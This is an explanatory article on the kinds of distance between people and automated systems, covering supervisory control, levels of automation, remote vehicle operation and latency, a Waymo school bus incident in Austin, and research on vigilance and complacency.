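# Distance between humans and automated systems: observability, control and accountability

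## In what ways can a person be distant from an automated system?

Automation moves people away from the work that machines take over. A pilot who once flew by hand now sets a course and watches the instruments, and a clerk who once read every application now reads only the few that a program has flagged. Both still have some part in the result, but they do less of the work, see less of it, or hear about it later. "Distance" here means any such separation between a person and the work of an automated system. Human factors researchers, who study how well people and equipment suit each other, have long examined its effects. Philosophers and lawyers are also concerned with these effects, and ask who should answer for the harm an automated system does.

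Definitions of automation differ in breadth. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, covers only functions that people used to carry out and that a device or system now accomplishes independently. *History and future of human-automation interaction*, by Janssen, Donker and colleagues, quotes a wider definition from Britannica, which adds tasks that would be impossible without machines. The wider definition fits modern systems better, since much of what they do, such as screening millions of messages a day, was never done by people. Neither definition requires a computer, though drones, chatbots and automated cars all have one. The people involved have also changed. Janssen and colleagues reviewed fifty years of papers in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* and found growing attention to automation used by people with no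 training in it.

### Supervisory control

When a machine does the detailed work, the person usually becomes its supervisor. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied this role in people who remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares the supervisor to a boss who gives staff broad directions. The staff turn those directions into detailed actions and report back in summary. How closely the boss has to be involved depends on how capable the staff are.

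In the strict sense of supervisory control, a person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while a computer acts on the world through its own sensors and motors and corrects its actions based on what it senses. In a looser sense, the computer only condenses data for display, or turns a command into a series of detailed actions without checking their effect. Sheridan and Hennessy note that supervisors may be unable to tell which of these the computer is doing, because they see and act only through it.

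They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn. For example, the operator of a chemical plant chooses a target temperature, enters it, watches the readings and makes small adjustments to the setting, takes over a valve by hand when the pressure climbs, and picks a lower target next time. The adjustments during monitoring happen quickly. Interventions take longer to lead to new instructions, and experience takes longest to change the plans.

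In any system complex enough to need a supervisor, nobody can follow every event at once. Sheridan and Hennessy add that the layers of control are only loosely connected, so each layer tends to hide what happens in the others. This is efficient in normal operation, but it makes the system's state very hard for the supervisor to work out when something breaks.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's place in an automated system come from control engineering. In a control loop, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions to actuators such as motors or brakes. The actuators change something in the world, and the sensors detect the change. People "in the loop" are part of this process. People "on the loop" watch it run without them and can intervene. "Out of the loop" is the least precise term and can mean that a person lacks control, information, or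 both.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace much of the confusion to the double meaning of "in the loop". They distinguish an information loop, which covers what reaches the person, from a control loop, which covers what the person can change. A colleague who promises to keep someone in the loop is promising news, and nobody expects the recipient to act on it. An airline passenger can follow the flight on a seat-back map but has no control over it. A guard with an emergency stop button can halt a machine that is out of sight, but has almost no information about what it is doing. Wilson and colleagues read the research on "out-of-the-loop" performance as mainly about information: operators lose track of what the automation is doing and then cope badly when it fails.

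They also argue that a system that decides on loans or job applications has no real loop. A robot has one, because its instructions go back to the place its information came from. A loan or hiring system takes information from many sources, and nobody routinely sends the decision back to them. Saying that such a system has a "human in the loop" suggests safety without specifying what the human does, a practice they call "humanwashing", after "greenwashing". This argument is a little too strong, because a lender who studies last month's refusals and changes the threshold has closed a loop, though a slow one. But that doesn't help the applicants already refused, so the criticism still holds for them.

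### Five kinds of distance

The idea that automation separates people from their work in more than one way is old. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists "physical and temporal separation from a task" among the forms of alienation that automation can bring, along with deskilling, the loss of worker control and the abandonment of responsibility. But there is no agreed list of distances and no common unit for them. The five kinds used here are only a way to organize the evidence.

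**Physical distance** is separation in space, as when an operator on shore controls an undersea vehicle whose arm is working on the seabed.

**Temporal distance** is separation in time. It may be latency, the delay before a signal reaches the operator or a command reaches the system, or it may last days, as when a manager reads a weekly audit. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort oversight into three modes by timing: in real time, after the event and in advance. For them, the number of hours matters less than whether a person can act before the output takes effect. If an agency holds back a batch of decisions until someone has reviewed it, even a slow reviewer can still change those decisions. If the decisions have already gone out, the reviewer can change only future ones. Oversight in advance means setting limits on what the system may do, then revising them based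 on how it behaves.

**Functional distance** is the share of the task that the machine performs. A driver whose car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself is functionally distant from the driving.

**Informational distance** depends on how much a person can see of the system's state and the reasons for its actions. Engineers use the term observability for how well someone can work out the true state of a system and its surroundings from the display. Baum and Laux give the example of an operator who oversees a fleet of warehouse robots through camera feeds and aggregate figures. The operator may notice that deliveries have slowed but not know why one robot chose a longer route.

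More information from a system does not always bring a person closer to the facts. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who works for a long time with software that warns of patients in danger. The clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger gradually comes to follow its warnings. The clinician then knows the system well but may fail to notice what it misses. Baum and Laux's test is whether the person could have reached the same judgement independently.

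**Organisational distance** arises when separate groups of people design a system, put it to use and run it day to day. Baum and Laux borrow the terms "provider" and "deployer" from the European Union's AI Act. The provider develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. The clinician in intensive care can override a warning or adjust an alarm threshold, but has to refer the problem to senior staff or the provider when the software keeps missing a pattern. The provider also keeps updating the system while the hospital uses it, so a change that affects the ward may come from an outside company.

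### Stages and levels of automation

Functional distance has the most developed theory of the five. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They divide a task into four stages:

1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. selecting a decision or action
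4. carrying the action out

A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Software that scans mammograms and marks likely abnormalities does much of the acquiring and analysing, while the radiologist still decides whether the patient needs further tests. An automatic emergency brake performs all four stages. Two "partly automated" systems can therefore leave people with quite different jobs.

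Parasuraman and colleagues describe how far automation goes within a stage using a ten-level scale that began with Sheridan and Verplank's undersea work. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts on its own. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, but does so only on request at level 8, and only if the program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

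Other scales are shorter. One described by MITRE, an American research organisation, has five modes. In the first, the person works unaided, and in the second, the person works with the system's suggestions. In the third, the system decides and acts with the person's agreement. In the fourth, the person can only veto, and in the fifth, the person does nothing.

These scales give engineers a common language, but they have drawn steady criticism. Their main problem is that they combine several things that vary separately into a single dimension. At levels 7, 8 and 9, for example, the computer does the same amount of work, and only what the person is told about it changes. The scale measures functional distance up to about level 7 and informational distance for the next few levels. It leaves out physical distance, as well as who designed the system and who runs it.

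Other objections concern the usefulness of levels. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on a paper by the engineer David Kaber, who collected several of these objections, including that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning question how well levels predict operators' performance. They recall a 1985 complaint that older methods of dividing work between people and machines assumed there would be large quantities of data on human performance, fitted to the conditions of each new design. A level is best read as a description of who does what, not a forecast of how well the person will do their part.

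### Taking part and correcting

Baum and Laux argue that the move from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, although the scale shows it as a step the same size as the others. At level 5 the system acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. If the person falls asleep, the process stops at level 5 but every action goes ahead at level 6.

They use this to distinguish two general kinds of human involvement. Involvement is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce its output without the person's contribution, so the person acts like a gate. It is *corrective* if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override it, as with a switch. They propose reserving "in the loop" for constitutive involvement and "on the loop" for corrective involvement. The distinction depends only on whether the process can produce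 its output without the person. A compulsory signature is therefore constitutive even if the signatory never reads the page. An attentive monitor who lets a hundred sound decisions pass has not caused any of them, although the monitor would have stopped a bad one.

One person can have different kinds of control over the same machine. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to approve or override, so the driver can only influence it by adjusting its settings beforehand. A buyer would therefore learn very little from hearing the whole car described as "human in the loop".

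The distinction also clarifies human oversight, which means monitoring an automated system with both the task and the means of correcting or stopping it. Baum and Laux treat oversight as a corrective role in which the overseer must also be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Baum and Laux use this difference to contrast two EU laws. Many readers take Article 22 of the data protection regulation, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", to require a human in the decision process, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. A well-prepared person who can stop a system may protect people better than an inattentive one who must approve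 each decision.

This use of the word sometimes differs from ordinary speech. Most people would call a pharmacist an overseer if she must release every prescription and does check each one. Baum and Laux would say that she holds two conflicting roles, because running a process makes a person familiar with it but can reduce the critical distance needed to check it. On this view some separation is useful, and where one person has to do both, they recommend that somebody independent review the overall pattern of decisions. Philosophers use the term "meaningful human control" when they discuss the further question of whether an overseer's control is good enough for people to remain morally responsible for what the system does.

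### How the kinds come apart

The five kinds of distance do not rise and fall together. For example, a driver whose car is driving itself sits inside it with their hands off the wheel, while a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates a car from a desk in another city.

| Kind of distance | Driver with hands off the wheel | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | In the car | In another city |
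| Temporal | Almost none | Latency of the pictures and the commands |
| Functional | The car steers and brakes | The person steers and brakes |
| Informational | A direct view of the road, but little sight of what the software has detected | Only what the cameras and other sensors send |
| Organisational | Often the car's owner, apart from its maker | Often an employee, apart from the maker and the passengers |

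The driver in the car is physically near and functionally far, and the remote driver is the reverse. In remote assistance, the person is far in both senses, because they are elsewhere and give advice or information to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. News reports often fail to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, though a slow connection matters far more to someone who is steering than to someone who answers an occasional question.

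All these people need *situation awareness*. The standard account, which goes back to the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. The first is perception, as when a driver notices brake lights ahead. The second is comprehension, when the driver understands that the traffic has stopped. The third is projection, when the driver anticipates that the car will reach the queue within a few seconds. Each level depends on the one before it, and a failure at any level can leave a person unready to act.

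Distance can reduce situation awareness in different ways. A remote driver who is paying close attention may still miss something the cameras do not show, while a driver in the car may miss something visible through the windscreen because they are not looking. Janssen and colleagues cite a review of research on driving assistance which found that automation makes drivers more likely to take up other tasks, which reduces their awareness of the situation. They also report that in the first fatal crash of a Tesla Model S driving with partial automation, the driver had been visually distracted for a prolonged period shortly before the impact. The source of the distraction is unknown. They suggest that misplaced trust in the automation may have contributed.

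## What can an operator in another place see, and what is lost on the way?

A remote operator can react only to what arrives on the screen or through the headset. In control engineering, a system is *observable*, in the sense Rudolf Kalman gave the word around 1960, if someone who records its outputs for long enough can work out its internal state. If two different states produce the same outputs, the system is not observable, and even a skilled, attentive operator cannot tell from the record which state it is in.

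Suppose the state of a car on a straight road consists of its position and speed. An observer with a series of position readings can work out the speed by seeing how quickly the position changes, but a single reading is not enough. Similarly, a few seconds of video will show whether a lamp is flashing or off, but a photograph taken between flashes will not. Speed readings alone never reveal the car's position, however long the observer watches, because two cars a mile apart, both travelling at 30 mph, give identical readings.

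Observability limits an operator's situation awareness, which may still be much worse than that limit if the operator overlooks or misreads something plainly on the screen. From outside, this failure looks the same as one caused by missing information, but it needs a different remedy. The system needs another camera or a better one if the display lacked the crucial fact, but if the operator missed it, the problem is the layout, the training or the time available.

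### Driving, assisting and monitoring

How much an operator needs to see depends on the job. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) separates remote driving from remote assistance by where the operator's input goes inside the vehicle. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and then acts on the steering, throttle and brakes. The operator is assisting if the vehicle uses the input only to sense or plan, and driving if the input goes directly to the controllers or actuators. The operator's equipment does not determine which it is. In a hypothetical example, a car has stopped for a dark patch on the road, which may be an object or only a shadow. The operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to show whether to go round the patch or over it. This is still assistance if the software treats the input as a judgement about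 the patch and works out the movements itself.

Remote monitoring means observing and assessing the data that the vehicle sends. Many papers list it as a third kind of remote operation, alongside remote driving and remote assistance. Shi and colleagues treat it as part of the other two, because people monitor well only when they have a defined purpose and know what to detect or react to. A remote driver has to monitor throughout. A remote assistant can usually stop watching once the vehicle has its answer. But if the answer sends the vehicle somewhere its software would not have gone alone, such as through a space where it had detected an object, the vehicle may no longer avoid collisions reliably, and Shi and colleagues hold that someone must keep watching.

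Not everyone uses these terms this way. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (2021), Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues use "remote assistance" for help with breakdowns and passengers' questions, and "remote management" for authorising a stopped shuttle to restart, which Shi and colleagues would call assistance. Companies' practices also differ. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven developers of automated vehicles about their remote staff. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, nearly all denied that their staff drive vehicles remotely, but Tesla's staff can do so at up to 10 mph.

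Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine specialists what an operator's screen should show, five of them about remote driving and four about remote assistance. The specialists rated 57 items at each stage of a session as 0 (irrelevant), 1 (nice to have) or 2 (necessary). The table gives the average ratings for some items. Its last column covers the stage when the car is driving itself and the operator is at most watching. That column shows the lower and higher of the two groups' averages.

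| Item | Remote driving | Remote assistance | Car driving itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.80–1.25 |
| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.40–1.75 |
| Who has control | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.20–1.50 |
| Outside sound | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.40–0.50 |
| Cabin sound | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.50–1.00 |
| Steering angle | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Predicted collision | 1.40 | 1.75 | 0.40–0.50 |
| Latency | 1.60 | 1.50 | 0.75–0.80 |

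Drivers need sound and the state of the controls more than assistants do, and someone who is only watching needs little more than the speed and general condition of the vehicle. Across all the items, the ratings for driving were only 0.22 higher on average than those for assistance, and the specialists thought maps and route information were more important for assistance. With so few people in each group, one person changing their mind moves an average by 0.2 or more, so small differences in the table mean little. The ratings are also opinions about what operators need, and nobody in this part of the work tested whether operators performed worse without an item.

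### What the picture leaves out

Most remote operators rely on video. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) points out that the picture covers only part of the scene and is flat. A driver in the car can look over a shoulder, and can use both eyes and head movement to help judge distance. An operator watching a flat screen is left with weaker cues, such as cars looking smaller when they are further away.

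They also ran an experiment on what people take in from such a picture. Ten British drivers watched eight videos of motorways, A roads, country roads and residential streets on their own computers. Half of each person's videos had a rear view in the top left corner, about where a mirror would be. When a video stopped, the participants said aloud what was happening and what would happen next. The usual method is to freeze a simulation and ask people set questions about it, which can reveal only the kinds of awareness that the researcher thought to ask about. The open answers mixed understanding with prediction, whereas in the standard account of situation awareness prediction builds on understanding. The finding is useful for understanding how people describe a scene, but it doesn't settle how trained operators would handle one, since the sample was tiny and nobody had to make a decision.

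In a preliminary study, Mutzenich and colleagues noticed that the road noise in their videos probably gave viewers a clue to the car's speed. They removed it before the main experiment because some participants might have had their sound off and others not. Many remote operators also hear no road noise, and may not realise that anything is missing.

*Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) lists what a remote driver cannot feel, including acceleration, the slope of the road and the resistance of the pedals. People at a screen also misjudge speed and depth. Numbers can replace some of this information. A speedometer replaces the sensation of speed quite well, but a remote driver has to look at it and think about the reading, while a driver in the seat would feel that the car was going too fast for the bend.

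Operators also usually enter a session without context and may not know what led the vehicle into its situation, as Tener and Lanir note. A driver who had come down the same street would have seen the temporary signs and the queue forming. To make up for this, Tener and Lanir's interface has a bar along the top of the screen showing the road rules in force, signs from earlier stretches of road and warnings of what lies ahead. They built it as a prototype of 175 linked screens covering three situations (a police roadblock, a merge into heavy traffic and a fixed obstacle) and tried it with 14 experienced remote operators. The design assumes that a vehicle will usually recognise why it is stuck, so that the software can offer a short menu of suitable commands, such as "Bypass from left". If the vehicle gets the reason wrong, the menu will steer the operator towards the wrong response.

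Vehicles tend to need help in places where their sensors do badly. Mutzenich and colleagues report that in 2019 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recorded 110 disengagements, or handovers from the software to a human driver, in 1.45 million miles of testing in California. Perception problems caused 61 of them. Other companies' reasons for disengagements included sun glare and heavy rain. A remote operator who looks through the vehicle's own cameras will often see the same glare. People are much better than software at interpreting a strange scene, but a remote operator has only what the cameras record.

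Adding more to the screen may not help either, because the operator has to find the relevant item among the rest. In a second study, Wolf and Diermeyer had 36 people guide a car along about 50 metres of an American street by clicking on a series of photographs. One version of the display showed everything all the time, and the other hid many items while the car was driving itself. With the sparser version, the average time fell from 76.7 to 64.8 seconds and the average usability score rose from 68.5 to 76.6 out of 100, but misplaced clicks rose from 10 to 14. Everyone used the full version first and then repeated the same scene with the sparser one, so practice may account for much of the gain. The study supports a sparser screen for convenience, but because nothing in the photographs moved, it doesn't show whether operators would notice more of a live scene.

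### When the screen shows more

Cameras can also show a controller more than the view from a tower window. Since 2021 air traffic controllers at Swanwick in Hampshire have directed aircraft at London City Airport using cameras on a mast there. They can zoom in on a distant aircraft, and the software can display its call sign next to it, so they no longer have to look down at a radar display and then find the right aircraft outside. Some remote towers also use infrared cameras, which show people and animals on a dark runway.

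Control towers are easier to run remotely than cars because an airport doesn't move. Engineers can choose the best spots for the cameras, test them in all weathers and connect them by cable, whereas a car's cameras travel with it and send their pictures over a mobile network. Controllers in a tower never felt the aircraft move, so they don't lose that sense by working remotely. They also talk to the pilots by radio and follow the traffic for a whole shift, so they know what led up to a situation, unlike an operator called to a stranded car.

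Remote operators of cars can get some of the same benefits. Wolf and Diermeyer describe displays at Motional, Zoox and Cruise that put a simplified drawing of the road and the detected objects beside the video. Tener and Lanir's interface combines the sensors into a view from outside the vehicle, which a driver inside doesn't have. But the vehicle's own perception software produces the simplified drawing, so if the software misses a cyclist, the drawing looks the same as it would if the cyclist weren't there. The operator needs the video, or another source independent of that software, to notice the cyclist.

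### The age of the picture

A remote operator sees pictures late because the vehicle has to compress them, the network has to carry them, and the control centre has to unpack and display them. A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres a second, so a picture 250 milliseconds old shows the car about 3.4 metres behind its true position.

For a remote driver that is only part of the delay, because the command has to travel back. The distance covered before the car begins to respond is

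distance = speed × (delay of the picture + operator's reaction time + delay of the command)

If the signal takes 250 milliseconds each way and the remote operator takes one second to react, a car at 30 mph travels 20.1 metres before it responds. With a driver in the seat who reacts as quickly, it travels 13.4 metres. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the distances are about 6.7 and 4.5 metres.

The companies gave Senator Markey's office the following one-way delays. The last column shows how far a car travels during each delay at 30 mph. It is for comparison only, since a car is often stopped when it requests help.

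| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100–140 ms | 1.3–1.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.7 m |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | 2.0 m |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | 3.4 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 ms | 4.0 m |
| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.5 m |
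| Aurora | No figure | – |
| Tesla | No figure | – |

These figures are not directly comparable. Waymo reports medians, so half of its messages take longer, and a median doesn't show how much longer. May Mobility's worst case is more than three times its typical delay. The senator had asked how long it takes a person to begin dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle then takes to carry out the person's input. Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026) reprints his questions with the reply from Aurora, a trucking company. The companies mostly gave the network's delay, which leaves out the wait for a free agent and the time the agent needs to understand the scene. Those may well be many times longer than a quarter of a second.

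The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Its source is a single 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. Delays of that size are a reasonable concern, because a driver who sees the car's drift late keeps correcting after the car has straightened, overshoots, and then has to correct the other way. But 300 milliseconds is a poor general limit because the risk varies with speed. In that time a car travels 4 metres at 30 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. The senator's office also does not specify whether it means the delay one way or for the round trip. If it means the round trip, a vehicle with a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction has already reached the limit. One of Wolf and Diermeyer's specialists said that research still has to establish the latency requirement, and that still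 seems to be the case.

No one has established a latency threshold for remote assistance, as the senator's office acknowledges. The vehicle still does its own steering and braking, so a late answer does not make it swerve. Delay matters if the answer is no longer true when it arrives. "There is a gap in the traffic" may be false two seconds later, while "the object ahead is a cardboard box" will still be true. Tener and Lanir accordingly suggest that an operator might take over the driving to merge at a busy junction, but could just advise a car that has met a fixed obstacle.

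If the connection fails or nobody answers, the companies rely on the vehicle to stop safely, usually at the side of the road. Aurora told the senator that its trucks would then pull off the motorway and that their safety should not depend on a reply. The senator's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without advice, even though it has just asked for advice.

### The school bus in Austin

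A case from Texas shows how much can depend on one answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent them. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

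A school bus heading west had stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction with no divider, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car, a Jaguar I-Pace, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

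The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No". It has not published what was on the agent's screen, so it is not yet possible to tell whether the picture did not show the signals or the agent missed them. The prompt may have contributed because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Distance alone seems unlikely to explain the answer. The agent was in the United States,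 where Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds, and both vehicles were stationary. The drivers of the other five vehicles were at the scene and also passed the bus, though they may have seen the signals and ignored them.

A month later, in *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo stated that its agents respond to specific requests and do not drive the cars or continuously monitor them. The car's software can use or reject their advice. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Aurora, May Mobility and Zoox gave Senator Markey similar assurances. Zoox wrote that its vehicles would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

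The senator's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance, and the way the system works supports that argument. A vehicle can reject advice only on the basis of something it has detected itself. If an agent approves a path and a pedestrian steps into it, the sensors will pick up the pedestrian and the car can brake. In Austin, the software requested help because it was uncertain, so it had little basis for overruling the agent's answer. The ability to reject advice therefore protects less against wrong answers to the vehicle's requests for help than against mistakes about things the vehicle handles well.

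Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses before that morning. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a first investigation on 17 October 2025, after a driverless Waymo car passed a stopped bus. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it very likely that there had been other such incidents. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

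The Austin car passed the bus after the repair, since Waymo had finished installing the update by 17 November 2025. International Business Times's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further investigation on 6 November 2026 into whether the repair had worked. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) adds that most of the incidents happened after the update, and lists 19 violations from Austin's school district and six from Atlanta's schools. The Austin count appears to be old, because Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, cited the same 19 in a message asking whether Waymo planned a recall. Those violations would therefore have happened before the recall of December 2025 and the incident on East Oltorf Street.

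On 17 November 2026 Waymo also stopped driving on California's freeways on the orders of the state's motor vehicle department. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to construction zones on Highway 101, not to the school buses. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period includes the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it. NHTSA will also have to establish what caused the incidents after the update. A change to the driving software can make a car wait longer or request help more often, but it cannot by itself stop an agent in another state from giving the wrong answer.

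## Why do people respond badly when a system they are watching fails?

A remote assistant usually starts work when a vehicle sends a request, but someone watching a system that runs by itself may not get one. They have to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and take over, sometimes after hours without having to intervene. People who have been watching are often slower and less accurate at this than people who were doing the work themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

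Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, divides the problem into loss of skill, which takes months or years, and loss of situation awareness, which can happen within one shift. The loss of awareness has several causes, which tend to build on each other. With little to do, the watcher's attention drifts. The machine keeps getting things right, so the watcher checks it less. They also absorb less of what they see because they aren't using it to make decisions. The machine may also have removed sounds, forces and small corrections that used to show how the work was going. When the failure comes, the watcher has to work out what is happening while the situation gets worse.

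### Attention and rare events

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied drifting attention for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War, when radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing targets late in their watches. He sat people in front of a blank dial whose single pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the person had to press a key. In the results he published in 1948, people missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second. They got only slightly worse over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Watching is also harder work than it looks. Endsley cites research by Joel Warm and colleagues in which people rated the workload of monitoring as high.

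Twelve signals in half an hour is much more frequent than the failures of a good autopilot. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested the effect of rarity by asking people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, partly because they gave up each search sooner.

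Some of these misses are reasonable. Suppose a gauge flickers in a way that might mean a fault. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgements, gives the point at which it pays to respond:

evidence needed = (chance of no fault ÷ chance of a fault) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The strength of a flicker as evidence is how many times more likely it is when there is a fault than when there isn't. If faults are as common as normal readings and a missed fault is as bad as a false alarm, any ratio above 1 is enough to treat the flicker as a fault. If only one reading in a hundred is a fault, the ratio must exceed 99. That threshold falls to about 2 if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. A person who has seen thousands of normal readings may therefore dismiss a weak sign of trouble without being lazy or tired, though someone who didn't look has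 no such excuse.

Most experiments on automation include several failures per session, so participants learn to expect them. A pilot or plant operator, by contrast, may meet a particular failure once in a career. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman came closer to that situation in a 1996 experiment by including only one failure per session. People were more likely to miss it in the last ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the first ten.

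### Checking less than the system deserves

Parasuraman, Molloy and Indramani Singh studied complacency in 1993, using a simplified set of cockpit tasks. The participants kept a cursor on a target and managed fuel by hand, while a program watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The participants had to notice and correct any faults the program missed. The program caught a constant share of the faults for some participants, either 56% or 88%, and switched between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

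People whose program varied in reliability noticed 82% of the faults it missed, while people whose program was constant noticed only 33%. It made little difference whether the constant rate was high or low, even though a program that misses nearly half the faults obviously needs watching. Consistent performance seems to have put people at ease even when it was poor. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught most of the faults with either program.

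The second experiment suggests that complacency depends on whether other tasks compete for attention. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reached the same view in a 2010 research review. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, mostly when people also had manual tasks to do, and concluded that practice alone does not cure it. They also linked it to automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's advice instead of weighing the evidence.

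But an operator can miss a failure without being complacent. An operator with four displays to watch should look least often at the most dependable one, and will then sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter has to show that the operator looked less often than the machine's record warranted. The 1993 result is fairly good evidence of complacency with the program that caught only 56% of faults. It is less clear whether operators were complacent with the better program, and accident reports rarely contain enough information to tell.

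### Watching compared with deciding

Endsley and Esin Kiris wanted to know whether automation harms people's awareness even when they keep looking. In their 1995 experiment, people made a series of navigation decisions for a car journey, choosing between routes with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. They compared five levels of control:

1. The person chose without help.
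2. The program recommended a route and the person chose.
3. The program chose and acted if the person agreed.
4. The program chose and acted unless the person vetoed it.
5. The program did everything.

The expert system then failed, and everyone had to choose without it. People who had worked under full automation took longer to make their first decision than those who had chosen by hand throughout. People at the levels in between, who still had some part in the decision, generally slowed down less.

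Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness by asking questions. People who had used the automation reported basic facts about the routes about as well as people who had worked by hand, so they had evidently been looking, but they did worse on questions about what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris therefore thought inattention was an unlikely explanation and attributed the difference to passive processing: people have to compare the facts and relate them to a goal when they choose a route themselves, but can read the same facts without doing either when they watch a program choose.

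This fits an older finding in memory research that people remember words they produce themselves better than words they only read. It also means that making people look at the screen, for example by tracking their eyes, may not restore their understanding. However, the experiment was small and the task was simple, and a few extra seconds over a route matter much less than they would in a cockpit. The experiment identifies a plausible mechanism but can't show how much harm that mechanism does at work.

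People do not necessarily respond better after experiencing a failure. Arathi Sethumadhavan tested air traffic control with different amounts of automation and expected the first failure to make people more cautious. She told General Aviation News (2009) that the groups with more automation still had lower situation awareness in the next scenario and were slower to detect a second failure.

### Feedback that disappears

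A person doing a job by hand gets information from the effort it takes. A pilot whose aircraft keeps rolling to the left has to hold the controls to the right, and so knows something is wrong. An autopilot can make the same correction silently until it reaches its limit and disconnects, leaving the pilot with a problem that has been growing for some time. On Air Transat Flight 236, which ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001, an automatic transfer of fuel between tanks helped hide a leak from the crew.

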